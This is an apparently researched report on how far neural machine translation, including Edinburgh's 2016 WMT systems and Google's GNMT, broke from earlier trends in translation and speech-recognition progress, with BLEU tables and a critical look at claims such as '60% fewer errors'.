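The judges preferred the neural system in all eight comparisons, although its average lead in BLEU was only 1.6 points. In Romanian-to-English translation, they ranked the neural system above Edinburgh's phrase-based system even though the neural system's BLEU score was 1.3 points lower. BLEU may therefore have understated the neural gain in 2016, much as it understated the quality of PROMT.

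The neural systems' success was not universal. In both Russian directions, a joint entry by Edinburgh and Poznań, which used neural networks to score translations inside a phrase-based system, ranked at least as high as the fully neural one. Edinburgh entered no neural system from Finnish into English, where its phrase-based system shared first place. The neural systems had their largest BLEU leads in German, the language of the fixed-text series, so that series probably exaggerates the typical gain.

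### Subword units

The pointers and dictionaries that researchers added to the 2014 networks could supply words missing from the vocabulary but could not inflect or combine them. The Edinburgh team instead split rare words into pieces using byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression method.

1. The program splits every word in the training texts into single letters and marks where each word ends.
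2. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often and merges the two into one new symbol.
3. It repeats this a set number of times, in Edinburgh's case 89,500, and keeps the list of merges in order.
4. To process a new text, it applies the same merges in the same order.

Suppose a training text contains "hot" four times, "hotter" twice, "letter" three times and "got" once. The letters "o" and "t" appear together seven times, more than any other pair, so they become one symbol, "ot". The most common pair is then "h" and "ot", which occurs six times and becomes "hot". Frequent words soon become single symbols, while rare ones remain in several pieces. The network can therefore produce any word whose letters it has seen, including words that were not in its training data.

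This is especially useful in German, which forms long compounds. Given a sentence about "the indoor temperature", an early network with attention produced the "unknown" marker, and another with a very large vocabulary produced "Innenpool", which means "indoor pool". Edinburgh's network joined two pieces into the correct "Innentemperatur".

According to the 2018 talk, subword units raised a neural system's BLEU score modestly, from 22.0 to 22.8 for English–German and from 19.1 to 20.4 for English–Russian. Statistical systems scored 24.4 and 24.3 on the same tests, so subword units alone did not put neural translation ahead.

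### Back-translation

Most of the remaining gain came from a new source of training data. Statistical systems had always used large amounts of text in the target language alone to train their language models. Neural systems needed sentence pairs, and adding a separate language model to them had hardly helped. Back-translation creates these pairs by machine-translating target-language sentences into the source language.

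1. To improve an English–German system, the researchers first train a system in the opposite direction, from German into English.
2. They use it to translate ordinary German news into English.
3. They train the English–German system on a mixture of real sentence pairs and these artificial ones.

The English side of an artificial pair contains machine errors, but a person wrote the German side, which the network learns to produce. Edinburgh added 3.6 million artificial pairs to 4.2 million real ones for English–German. The researchers measured a speed of 200,000 sentences a day on one graphics processor, so translating 3.6 million sentences would take 18 days.

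The English–German text of the 2015 contest shows what each step contributed.

| English–German system | BLEU on the 2015 text |
|---|---|
| Statistical, syntax-based | 24.4 |
| Neural, with subword units | 22.4 |
| With back-translation | 25.8 |
| With four saved versions of the network combined | 27.5 |
| With a second set of networks that write from right to left | 28.1 |

Without back-translation, the neural system was two points behind the statistical one, so the change of method alone did not produce the 2016 win. Part of the gain came from giving neural systems a resource that statistical systems already had, though the neural systems evidently made better use of it.

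More artificial data brought diminishing returns. From Czech into English, the first 2.5 million artificial pairs raised the score on the 2016 text by 4.1 points, and another 7.5 million added 0.7. The largest total gain was from Romanian into English, which had only 600,000 real pairs. Back-translation and several other changes, including dropout (randomly switching off units), raised that system's score from 22.7 to 33.9.

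### The 2016 gain in years of prior progress

On Edinburgh's fixed text, the best score rose from 20.3 in 2013 to 22.0 in 2015, or 0.85 points a year. The neural system then scored 24.7 in 2016. By the AI Impacts procedure, its lead over the trend was

(24.7 − 22.0) / 0.85 − 1 ≈ 2.2 years

The table repeats the calculation with other choices. Where both systems date from 2016, there is no elapsed time to subtract.

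| Earlier systems used for the rate | Points a year | Neural gain over the latest of them | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of each year, 2013–2015 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Best statistical system of each year, 2013–2016 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Phrase-based only, 2013–2016 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Phrase-based only, 2013–2015 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 14.6 |

Only the last row exceeds ten years, and it is the least representative of the state of the art because it leaves out both the syntax-based systems and the phrase-based improvement of 2016. The first row follows the procedure most closely. It would reach ten years only if the best system of 2013 had scored 21.5 instead of 20.3. An error of 1.2 points is possible but would be large for three scores from one laboratory on one text.

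Other uncertainties could shrink or enlarge the lead. The series covers only one university, and if Montréal's 2015 contest entry was also half a point better than the syntax-based system on the 2013 text, that year's record was 22.5 and the lead shrinks to one year. Edinburgh also used the 2013 text to monitor the training of some of its neural systems, which may have slightly raised their scores on it. But the neural system beat the syntax-based system by more on the new 2016 text (3.6 points) than on the 2013 text (2.6 points). Three years is also a short period for calculating a rate. Over the longer period covered by Graham and colleagues, English–German gains were between 0.5 and 1.5 BLEU points a year, depending on the correction for difficulty. At those rates, the neural system is 4.2 and 0.8 years ahead, respectively.

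Human ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on BLEU. In 2016 judges rated translations into English from Czech, German, Romanian and Russian on a 100-point scale much like the one Graham and colleagues had used. Averaged over the four languages, Edinburgh's neural systems scored 75.6 for fluency, compared with 66.9 for online-B, a strong commercial system. For adequacy, or how much of the meaning was kept, the scores were 73.4 and 72.4. At the corrected pace of 2007–2012, the lead in fluency equals about four years of progress and the lead in adequacy about six months. At the uncorrected pace, they equal just under ten years and about two and a half years. These estimates are rough because the two studies differ in languages, judges and comparison systems, but they agree with the analysis of the TED talks that neural translation greatly improved fluency and slightly improved adequacy.

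English–German could be an exception. Graham and colleagues found no improvement in fluency for that direction between 2007 and 2012, and at that rate any gain would equal an infinite number of years of progress. But their benchmark system was rated less fluent on the supposedly easier 2007 text, which suggests that the lack of improvement is partly due to a faulty correction for text difficulty.

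Yearly scores also make the change look more sudden than it was. On the 2015 text, the best English–German score rose in steps of no more than 1.6 points, from 24.4 for the syntax-based system to 24.9 for Montréal, 25.9 for a group of eight networks with attention, 26.5 for Edinburgh's first system with back-translation in November 2015, and 28.1 for its 2016 entry.

Edinburgh's score on the 2013 text rose by another 1.3 points in 2017, compared with 0.85 points per year before the switch. In 2016, its phrase-based systems for German had scored 3.5 to 5.8 points below its neural ones. *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18* (2018) reported that statistical baselines were often more than ten points below its strongest neural models. The tests and baselines differ, but the much larger gap suggests that the pace of improvement changed more than the first neural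 win indicated.

### From translation networks to general language models

The next change of method, from networks built for translation to general language models, is easier to measure within one year but no easier to place on a trend. The WMT organisers now have people mark individual errors in whole passages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs, while the human reference translations did so in only 6 of 15. Automatic scores had put Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one pair, probably because its developers had trained it to do well on similar scores. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Mathur, Lo and colleagues, 2024) had already tested how well automatic scores work on translations by language models. Comparing years has become harder still,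 since the organisers deliberately chose more difficult texts in 2025 and the method of human rating has changed several times. An older system run on the new texts could serve as a fixed benchmark, as in Graham and colleagues' study. NLLB, a translation network that Meta released in 2022, scored 24.1 out of 100 from English into Icelandic in 2025, compared with 77.6 for Gemini. But some of NLLB's outputs were outright failures, and it was not the best system of its time in every language, so the gap can't be converted into years of progress. That would require running the winners of several past contests on the same new texts and having the same people judge them.

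## Google Translate's switch in 2016

Google Translate had used phrase-based translation since its launch in 2006, and was still using it when Edinburgh's neural systems won most of the 2016 WMT contest. Its users then moved in one step to neural translation, which researchers had been improving in public for two years. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the replacement, called GNMT.

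### Making a deep network fast enough

Like the networks of 2014, GNMT has an encoder, a decoder and attention, but its encoder and decoder have eight LSTM layers each. Wu and colleagues found that plain stacks worked well up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. They therefore used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that each layer only has to learn a correction to its input. They also split rare words into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, using a method close to Edinburgh's subword units.

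Another change corrected two faults in how neural systems choose between candidate translations. Each extra word lowers the probability of a translation, so a search for the most probable one favours short sentences. The networks also sometimes left part of the source untranslated. GNMT ranks each candidate translation Y of a sentence X by

s(Y, X) = log P(Y | X) / [(5 + |Y|) / 6]^α + β Σ_i log(min(Σ_j p_ij, 1))

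where |Y| is the length of the translation and p_ij is the attention weight on source word i when the network writes output word j. The division makes up for part of the disadvantage of longer sentences. The last term penalises neglected source words. If the weights on a word add up to 1 or more, there is no penalty. If they add up to only 0.1, the candidate loses 0.2 × ln(10) ≈ 0.46 at Google's usual setting of β = 0.2. Together, the two adjustments raised the English–French score on the development texts from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU.

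Training on the 36 million public English–French sentence pairs took about six days on 96 graphics processors. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones. According to slides by Mike Schuster, who led the project, a week of training covered about 300 million pairs, only 15% of Google's English–French data (Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*).

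Speed was a harder problem. Lewis-Kraus reports that in February 2016 the network needed 10 seconds to translate a 10-word sentence. According to Schuster's slides, better algorithms and chips that Google had designed for neural networks cut the time per sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2 in two months. The chips do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. In a test, they translated 6,003 sentences in 384 seconds, compared with 1,322 on ordinary processors, and the BLEU score did not fall.

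These delays largely explain why the product lagged behind research. Le and Schuster announced the system on 27 September 2016 in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, writing that neural translation had not previously been fast or accurate enough for a service like Translate. A research group could wait hours for eight networks to translate a test set, but Translate had to serve 500 million monthly users quickly and for free.

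### A small gain over research, a large one over the product

The table compares GNMT with earlier results on the 2014 WMT tests. The Baidu system appeared in June 2016, while Google was still preparing to launch GNMT.

| System | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system in the comparison | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Luong and colleagues, eight networks (2014) | 37.5 | |
| Baidu, one network | 39.2 | 20.6 |
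| Baidu, eight networks | 40.4 | |
| GNMT, one network | 39.0 | 24.6 |
| GNMT, eight networks | 40.4 | 26.2 |
| GNMT, eight networks with extra training | 41.2 | 26.3 |

On English–French, GNMT's best score was 3.7 points above the record from 2014 but only 0.8 above Baidu's. The entire 0.8-point lead came from the extra training, which rewarded the network directly for scoring well on a measure similar to BLEU. Human raters gave the eight networks an average of 4.46 out of 6 before the extra training and 4.44 after it, so Google left that training out of the product.

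Wu and colleagues reported a larger lead on English–German, about four points, but they left out Edinburgh's 2016 system, which had won that year's contest in this direction.

Google's internal trial in early 2016 showed a much larger gain, seven BLEU points over the existing product on English–French. Lewis-Kraus puts the best scores of the time in the high 20s, well below the 37.0 that Edinburgh had reached on the WMT test in 2014, so the trial used different sentences and the two gains are not quite on the same scale. Most of the difference, though, comes from Google's choice to compare the network with its existing product. The WMT record rose by 4.2 points between 2014 and September 2016, in several steps by several laboratories, whereas the product went through the same change of method all at once.

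The delay doesn't explain all seven points. A single GNMT network, the kind Google put into the product, beat Edinburgh's phrase-based system by only two points on the public test. The larger gain in the trial could reflect Google's larger training collections, an old product that was weaker than Edinburgh's system, or the different test. Human ratings give little support to the idea that the old product was unusually weak for a phrase-based system. On the WMT sentences, eight networks together scored 0.59 points higher than Edinburgh's phrase-based system, while on Google's own English–French sentences one network scored 0.36 points higher than the old product.

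### Where "60% fewer errors" comes from

Wu and colleagues reported that GNMT reduced translation errors by an average of 60% compared with the old system. They based this figure on people's ratings of translations rather than a count of errors. People fluent in both languages saw a source sentence with three translations, from the old system, GNMT and a human translator, and rated each from 0 to 6. A 0 means complete nonsense, a 4 means the translation keeps most of the meaning but may have grammar mistakes, and a 6 means a perfect translation.

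For English to French, the old system averaged 4.932, GNMT 5.295 and the human translators 5.496. The reported improvement is the share of the gap between the old system and the humans that GNMT closed:

(5.295 − 4.932) / (5.496 − 4.932) = 0.363 / 0.564 ≈ 64%

The last column of the next table gives the same gain as a share of the old system's shortfall from a perfect score of 6. For English to French, that shortfall was 1.068 points, and GNMT reduced it by 0.363 points, or 34%.

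| Direction | Old system | GNMT | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English–French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English–Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish–English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French–English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese–English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

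By the second measure, the average improvement is about a third. Neither percentage is a count of mistakes, and the first depends heavily on how well the human translators did. French–English had the smallest gain of the six language pairs, 0.30 points, but the second-highest percentage on the first measure, because the old system was already close to the humans. Chinese–English had the largest gain, 0.57 points, and one of the lowest percentages. At the 2015 IWSLT contest, where the organisers counted corrections, the winning neural system needed 26% fewer.

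The ratings have other weaknesses. Each average comes from 500 sentences drawn at random from Wikipedia and news sites, and Wu and colleagues call these sentences relatively simple. Raters saw each sentence in isolation, so ignoring the rest of the page did not lower a system's score. Wu and colleagues also observed that fluent speakers did not always understand a sentence well enough to rate it accurately. Ambiguity and other sources of error affected even the human translations, which averaged between 4.6 and 5.5.

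The published averages have no margins of error. If the difference between two ratings of the same sentence has a standard deviation of one point, which is only a guess, an average over 500 sentences is uncertain by about 0.09 points either way. That is much smaller than the gains of 0.30 to 0.57 points, so GNMT was almost certainly better than the old system on these sentences. But it is larger than the 0.08-point gap between GNMT and the human translators in English–Spanish, so the 87% could easily have been 75% or 100%.

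The sentences also differed from what people typed into the service. Lewis-Kraus reports that Google had found many users translate odd fragments instead of full sentences. Schuster's slides list short, rare queries, dropped words and wrong numbers among the new system's remaining problems. In one Korean example, "5 days ago" became six days ago.

### Checking the claim about ten years

Google's claim that the switch brought more improvement than the previous ten years combined requires a figure for those ten years. Lewis-Kraus supplies part of one for BLEU. Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate, told the neural team that the old system had not gained even half of seven points in the last four years. That is less than 3.5 points, or under 0.88 a year. By the AI Impacts method, with one year subtracted for elapsed time, the switch was then at least

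7 / 0.88 − 1 ≈ 7 years

ahead of the product's own recent trend. It could have been well over ten, since Hughes gave only an upper limit.

It is less clear whether the gain exceeded that of the whole decade. Lewis-Kraus also reports that progress had slowed in the last four years, so the first six must have been faster. If the last four years brought three points, the decade brought more than 7.5, and the claim is false for English–French. The claim can be true only if the last four years brought less than 2.8 points, which is consistent with Hughes's remark but not established by it.

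Lewis-Kraus reports that the old system's human ratings had risen by only about 0.4 points since its launch. If so, the English–French product of 2006 would have scored about 4.5, well above the level at which a sentence keeps most of its meaning. In his slides, Schuster also describes a gain of more than 0.1 as significant and worth launching, so a decade of work by hundreds of engineers would have produced the equivalent of only four such improvements. This is possible if most improvements were tiny or helped only a few languages, but the total is low enough to be worth checking against the yearly ratings.

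Taken at face value, 0.4 points in ten years is 0.04 a year, which would put French–English about six years ahead of trend, English–French eight, and Chinese–English thirteen. Schuster's slides give larger gains, from 0.6 to 1.5 points, for translation into English from Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. The claim in the slides, that "some improvements" were as big as those of the last ten years combined, is also more cautious than the one in Google's announcement. It fits the ratings better because it does not extend the largest gains to every language.

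Public tests cannot supply the data for the missing years. In the 2008 translation evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, Google had the highest BLEU score in all four directions, including 47.7 for Arabic–English and 32.0 for Chinese–English (NIST (2008)). Google was therefore at the front of research two years after launching Translate, but NIST notes that companies generally entered research systems, not their products, and the texts changed from one evaluation to the next. NIST created a fixed "progress" test to measure each laboratory's improvement over time, but NIST (2009) does not list Google as a participant.

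A small outside study suggests that the old product was still improving in the years before the slowdown Lewis-Kraus describes. Lotz and Van Rensburg (2014, in *Translation technology explored*) used Google Translate to translate the same texts between Afrikaans and English in 2010, 2011 and 2012. They found that overall quality improved, but that unexpected new errors appeared in 2012. The study covers too few languages and years to estimate a rate of improvement for the whole service.

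Google evidently has the data to settle the matter. In June 2020 it published an animated chart of Google Translate's BLEU scores since shortly after the 2006 launch, but no table of yearly values (Caswell and Liang, 2020, *Recent Advances in Google Translate*). Caswell and Liang report that newer models had raised the average score by five points over GNMT across more than 100 languages, and by seven points for the 50 languages with the least training data. They call this comparable to the gain from the 2016 switch. If the old system really took ten years to improve by that much, the product made about the same progress again in less than four. The pace of improvement would then have changed as well as the level of quality, although part of the later gain came from better data collection and from training many languages together.

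### The rollout by language

Google began using GNMT for a tenth of its Chinese–English users in early September 2016, without telling them, and for all Chinese–English translations, about 18 million a day, by 27 September. The November announcement covered eight languages to and from English: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Translations between these languages and English made up more than 35% of translation queries, according to Android Authority's *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages* (2016). The dates below come from Schuster's slides.

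| Date | Languages switched | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | The first eight | 8 |
| March 2017 | Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Polish, Russian, Thai, Vietnamese | 15 |
| April 2017 | 26, mostly European and Indian | 41 |
| June–August 2017 | 56 more | 97 |

When Google made its claim about ten years of progress, about 95 of the service's 103 languages still used the old system. Each language improved suddenly, but a yearly average over the whole service would have spread the change across 2016 and 2017.

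### Outside comparisons of the old and new product

Some users noticed the change before Google announced it. In early November 2016, Jun Rekimoto, a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, saw people discussing a sudden improvement. He translated the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into Japanese himself and used Google to translate it back into English. In the new system's translation, no one had explained "what leopard wanted at that altitude". The old system's translation, a day earlier, had ended with "there is no that nobody explained". This is good evidence that users could notice the improvement unprompted, but Japanese was among the languages that gained most.

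*An Updated Evaluation of Google Translate Accuracy* (Aiken, 2019), the broadest comparison over time, repeated a 2011 test of translation from English into 50 languages and found that the average BLEU score had risen from 47 to 64, an increase of 34%. The test has only six items, five of them short phrases such as "My hovercraft is full of eels", and counts only single-word matches. Aiken also had to use different scoring software because the original was no longer available.

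Some of the scores look wrong. Five languages, including Arabic and Hindi, scored exactly zero in 2011, which is hard to believe because even one matching word from a working translator would earn some credit. Without those five, the average increase is 26%. The score for Chinese fell from 17 to 8, and the score for Japanese from 26 to 8. This may be because of how the scoring software divides text written without spaces. In NIST's 2008 results, one Google translation into Chinese scored 47.1 or 19.6 depending on how the scoring program divided it.

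Aiken also reports a 70.2% improvement for the six directions that Google had tested, and treats its closeness to Google's average of 69% as confirmation. But 70.2 is exactly the average of the six BLEU scores Aiken lists for the new system, so Aiken appears to have mistaken the average score for an improvement. In the three directions out of English, the listed scores rose from 67 to 78 for Spanish but fell from 91 to 89 for French and from 17 to 8 for Chinese. Even with perfect scoring, comparing 2011 with 2019 would measure the combined effect of the switch, five earlier years of phrase-based work and almost three later years of neural work.

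*Into the Black Box of Google Translate*, a larger independent study from Teach You Backwards, tested only the new product, across 108 languages. It found remarkably good results for certain formal texts in very few language pairs, but poor results in the vast majority of cases. Google had also tested formal text, using 500 sentences per direction from Wikipedia and the news, and all six directions were between English and a major language.

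## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Google Translate improved far more in 2016 than the best published research did, because the older product Google used for comparison had fallen behind. The gains reported in the other announcements also depended on what the new result was compared with. The table gives an early neural result for each test. A matched gain is measured against an older system that the same laboratory ran under similar conditions.

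| Test and year | Earlier yearly rate | Matched gain | Gain over the record | Lead over the earlier trend | Does any defensible calculation pass ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT phones, 2009 | 0.12 or 0.43 points | No data | 1.4 points | From −8 to 10.5 years | Just, if the flat years set the rate |
| US phone calls, 2011 | 6% | 33% fewer errors | None | −7 years | No |
| Bing voice search, 2010 | No data | 16% fewer errors | 13% fewer errors | No data | No data |
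| Google voice input and YouTube, 2012 | No data | 23% and 9% fewer errors, the first only roughly matched | No data | No data | No data |
| Broadcast news, 2012 | No data | 7% fewer errors | None | No data | No data |
| Arabic–English, NIST, 2014 | 1.2 BLEU | 3.0 BLEU | 3.3 BLEU | 0.7 years | No |
| English–French, WMT, 2014 | No data | 3.6 BLEU with 12 million sentence pairs | 0.5 BLEU with 36 million pairs | No data | Only if earlier progress was almost zero |
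| English–German, Edinburgh's series, 2016 | 0.85 BLEU | 2.6 BLEU | 2.7 BLEU | 2.2 years | No |
| Google Translate, 2016 | Under 0.88 BLEU | 7 BLEU over the old product, only roughly matched | 0.8 BLEU on English–French | At least 7 years over the product's own trend | Yes, for the product in some languages |

### Weak baselines and flat years

A network's gain over its laboratory's own baseline exceeds its gain over the record by the gap between the baseline and the record. On English–French, the phrase-based baseline was 3.7 BLEU below Edinburgh's record, so the best group of networks, trained on 36 million sentence pairs, beat the baseline by 4.2 points and the record by 0.5. A group trained on the same 12 million pairs as the baseline beat it by 3.6. On phone calls, Microsoft's 2011 baseline had an error rate of 27.4% on half of the RT03S test, 11.3 points worse than the 16.1% of IBM's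 2004 system on the whole test. Microsoft's network cut the baseline's error rate by 8.9 points.

For BBN's Arabic system and Edinburgh's German one, the gain over the laboratory's own baseline is almost equal to the gain over the record, because both laboratories had built leading systems of the older kind. In these two comparisons, the cleanest in the table, the neural systems are only 0.7 and 2.2 years ahead of the earlier trend.

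Every calculation that gives more than ten years uses a rate of improvement from a slow period, and the slow periods had different causes. Few laboratories ran their strongest systems on TIMIT between 1998 and 2008, and NIST held no public tests on English phone calls after 2004. The one German calculation above ten years leaves out the syntax-based systems, which were improving faster. Google's engineers, by contrast, worked on the product throughout its slow decade, but the evidence that progress was slow comes mostly from a reporter's account.

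The first neural result was usually a small part of the total improvement. On TIMIT, the record error rate fell by 1.4 points in 2009 and by another 5.3 by 2013. On English–French, the record BLEU score rose by 0.5 points in 2014 and by another 3.7 by September 2016. English–German is an exception, because the first neural result added 2.7 points in 2016 and later work added only 1.3 the next year. That later gain was still larger than the 0.85 points a year before the switch to neural systems.

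This faster pace did not last on the speech tests. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) notes that error rates on the two most studied benchmarks had fallen below the human rate several years earlier and then levelled off, although people still understood speech better than machines in most settings. It concludes that further gains on such tests no longer reflect practical value, and predicts that by 2030 researchers will have stopped publishing papers whose main result is a lower word error rate on a benchmark.

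### One component in speech, a whole system in translation

A deep network replaced only one part of a speech recogniser, so it was unlikely to perform much worse than the existing system. Even Microsoft's simplest network had an error rate only 2.4 points above that of Gaussian mixtures. The first fully neural translators kept none of the older components, and one of them scored 19.4 BLEU points below the phrase-based baseline.

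Some of the later progress in neural translation therefore only recovered abilities that phrase-based systems already had. Pointers and subword units let neural systems handle rare words, and back-translation let them use monolingual text in the target language. Until neural systems overtook the statistical ones, their rapidly rising scores did not improve the best available translations.

In speech recognition, laboratories replaced the language model, the hidden Markov model and the dictionary later and separately. Replacing the whole system therefore took about ten years, whereas in translation it happened in one experiment. The contrast isn't complete, because BBN gained three points in Arabic by adding neural networks to a statistical translator.

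In both fields, products followed the first research successes by about two years. Microsoft put deep networks into its service for searching recorded speech 22 months after the networks first succeeded in voice search, and Google announced its neural translator two years after a group of networks first beat a phrase-based baseline.

A company's delay in adopting a new method can turn a gradual change in research into a jump for users. Suppose an old method scores 30 and gains one point a year, while a new one scores 20 and gains five. They draw level at 32.5 after two and a half years, and from then on the best research score rises faster, but without a jump. If a company waits another year to switch, its score goes from 33.5 to 37.5 in a day, which is four years of progress at the old rate. Google Translate's history resembles this, since fully neural systems had passed the English–French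 record by the end of 2014, before it switched to them.

### How much text neural translation needed

In 2016 and 2017, whether neural translation was better than phrase-based translation depended on how much translated text was available. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained neural and phrase-based systems on the same English–Spanish text, starting with 1/1024 of it and doubling the amount each time.

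| English words of training text | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| 385.7 million, with a larger language model | 30.4 | No data |

The lines cross at about 15 million words. Trained on the smallest amount of text, the network turned a phrase about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body and self-determination. Trained on 32 times as much text, it translated the phrase correctly.

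From 24.1 million words upwards, each doubling of the translated text added about 0.9 points to the phrase-based system's score and 1.35 to the neural system's. At that rate, the phrase-based system would need nearly three more doublings, or between seven and eight times as much text, to make up the neural system's 2.7-point lead on the full data. But the lead shrank to 0.7 points when Koehn and Knowles gave the phrase-based system a language model trained on two billion words of Spanish.

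The networks also translated unfamiliar kinds of text badly. In a separate German–English experiment, systems were trained on medical documents and tested on laws. The neural system scored 3.9 BLEU and the phrase-based system 10.2. A network trained on the Koran translated a film subtitle meaning "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based systems often left unknown words in German, so readers could at least see that something was wrong. Contests such as WMT tested neural translation under favourable conditions, because they supply plenty of suitable training text for many language pairs.

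Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that much of neural translation's weakness on small datasets came from using settings chosen for large ones. They trained German–English systems on TED talks, with no other text. With 100,000 words, a network with the usual settings scored 0.0, while the phrase-based system scored 15.9. They added newer training techniques, cut the vocabulary of word pieces from 14,000 to 2,000, and randomly left out whole words during training. With these and smaller changes, the network reached 16.6.

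The win is narrow, but it moved the crossing point from about 15 million words to 100,000 or fewer, at least on this material. With 3.2 million words, the neural system scored 25.7 with the usual settings and 33.6 with the best ones, against 26.6 for the phrase-based system. Better settings and training techniques added nearly eight points, more than any first neural system in the table gained over the record. Some of these techniques date from after 2016, so a laboratory choosing between the methods at that time would still have had good reason to keep phrase-based translation for languages with little text.

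### Thirty directions on the same documents

The gain also varied greatly between languages when the amount of text was the same. In *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?*, Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang (2016) used 11.4 million sentences from United Nations documents, each available in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They trained a neural system for all 30 translation directions and compared it with phrase-based systems set up much like those the UN was using, testing them all on the same 4,000 sentences.

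The neural system did as well or better in every translation direction except French to Spanish. It gained 7 to 9 BLEU points wherever Chinese was one of the two languages, and its gains for Arabic were also large. The two methods were close for some other pairs, including French–English and Russian–English.

Stronger baselines matter here too. For Chinese and English, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues also tried hierarchical phrase-based translation, in which a phrase can contain gaps that other phrases fill. This helps with long-distance changes in word order. It improved on the ordinary phrase-based system, but by less than half as much as the neural system did. From French and Russian into English, it was the best of the three methods until the neural systems had trained for another eight days.

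The reported neural scores come from combining four saved versions of each network, which generally raised the score by up to two points. For English–French, the combination scored 51.4 and the best single version scored 49.7. In translation directions where the methods scored close together, a difference of that size could determine which one scored higher.

Chinese is therefore the best candidate for a large break from trend in translation. In human ratings, Google's Chinese–English system also showed one of the largest improvements over the old product, about 13 years' worth at the product's reported pace. But in 2014 BBN's neural networks put Chinese–English only about two years ahead of trend, and the UN test has no earlier dated scores from which to calculate a rate.

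### What faster processors and more data explain

Faster processors explain much of why deep learning advanced in speech recognition when it did. Hinton and colleagues point out that Gaussian mixtures are much easier than networks to train on many machines at once. Networks adjust their weights after each small batch of examples, and this work is harder to divide. A laboratory with a large cluster of ordinary computers could therefore do more with mixtures than with networks. Graphics processors changed this by speeding up network training on a single machine. Dahl's team found one about thirty times faster than an ordinary processor, so the team's four days of training for Bing would otherwise have taken about four months.

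More data explains less of the improvement, because the recordings had existed for years and training time was a greater constraint than the supply of speech. IBM and SRI had about 2,000 hours of telephone speech in 2004, while Microsoft trained its 2011 network on 309. For Bing, Microsoft used 24 of the 2,100 hours it had.

Besides the processors, the choice of training target was also an obstacle. According to Hinton and colleagues, a network with only two hidden layers and no pretraining could beat the best Gaussian mixture models if it was trained to recognise thousands of context-dependent states. On the Bing voice search task, a similar change in training target had supplied about two fifths of the gain. Researchers might have found part of the improvement a few years earlier by making this change, though it is unclear whether the processors of 2004 would have made the experiment practical.

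Translation required both computing and data. Google's five networks of September 2014 each trained for about ten days on eight processors, or about 400 processor-days in all. They learned from 12 million sentence pairs, with roughly 300 million English words, far beyond the crossing point that Koehn and Knowles found. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom's 2013 network had only about 145,000 pairs, a few million words, which is probably one reason it was more useful for rescoring than for translating on its own. But phrase-based systems already used the larger collections, so a sudden supply of text can't explain why the change came in 2014.

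The computing needed for a competitive system then fell quickly. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues trained each of their networks in eight days on one gaming graphics card. That was a fiftieth of the processor-days behind Google's 2014 result, though their card was newer and their networks were different. With their own software, one such card translated 865 words a second, compared with 455 for the phrase-based system on 16 processor threads. Google needed its own chips because it ran a larger network for hundreds of millions of people, but an organisation like the UN could have switched to neural translation with ordinary consumer hardware.

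Computing also helped to sustain the later progress. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, an analysis of 1,527 papers from fields that include speech recognition and translation, found that computing requirements had risen dramatically and that this increase was central to better results. This supports a change in the pace of progress more than a one-time jump, because a method that improves with each new generation of processors keeps improving after its first success, as long as laboratories can pay for the machines.

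### Why speech looked like the clearer break

Early in 2017, the published results seemed to show that deep networks had brought a discontinuous advance in speech recognition but had perhaps not improved translation scores at all. The claim about speech rests on the older error curves for conversational speech, which level off well above 10%, and on the 2011 result of Seide and colleagues. That result looks like a discontinuity only against Microsoft's own baseline, since IBM had already done better in 2004. Microsoft's error rate of about 6% on Switchboard in 2016 is evidence of fast progress, but it came five years after the Seide result and followed many other changes.

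The translation half relies on the best scores in NIST's contests. For Arabic–English, these appear to fall from about 48 BLEU in 2008 to about 40 in 2012, while Chinese–English stays near 30. But the texts changed between the two contests, and Devlin's team credited the 2012 Arabic winner with 49.5, so whether scores rose or fell depends on which ones are used. Both contests also took place before neural translation was competitive, so they can't be used to measure its effect. Google's later scores of about 40 for English–French and 26 for English–German are for different language pairs and come from different tests.

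On tests that allow a direct comparison, neural translation systems beat the best earlier scores in 2014 and 2016, but the celebrated 2011 speech recognition result did not.

### Abrupt break, or steady gains under a new name

Those who see deep learning as an abrupt break can argue that it is unfair to compare a new method with the existing record. IBM's 2004 system processed each call three times and adapted to every speaker, whereas Microsoft's network did neither and had less than a sixth of the training speech. On this view, a fair test changes only the method, and that change removed a third of the errors at once. The weak first results in both fields would then show only that researchers had not yet combined the new method with everything else they knew.

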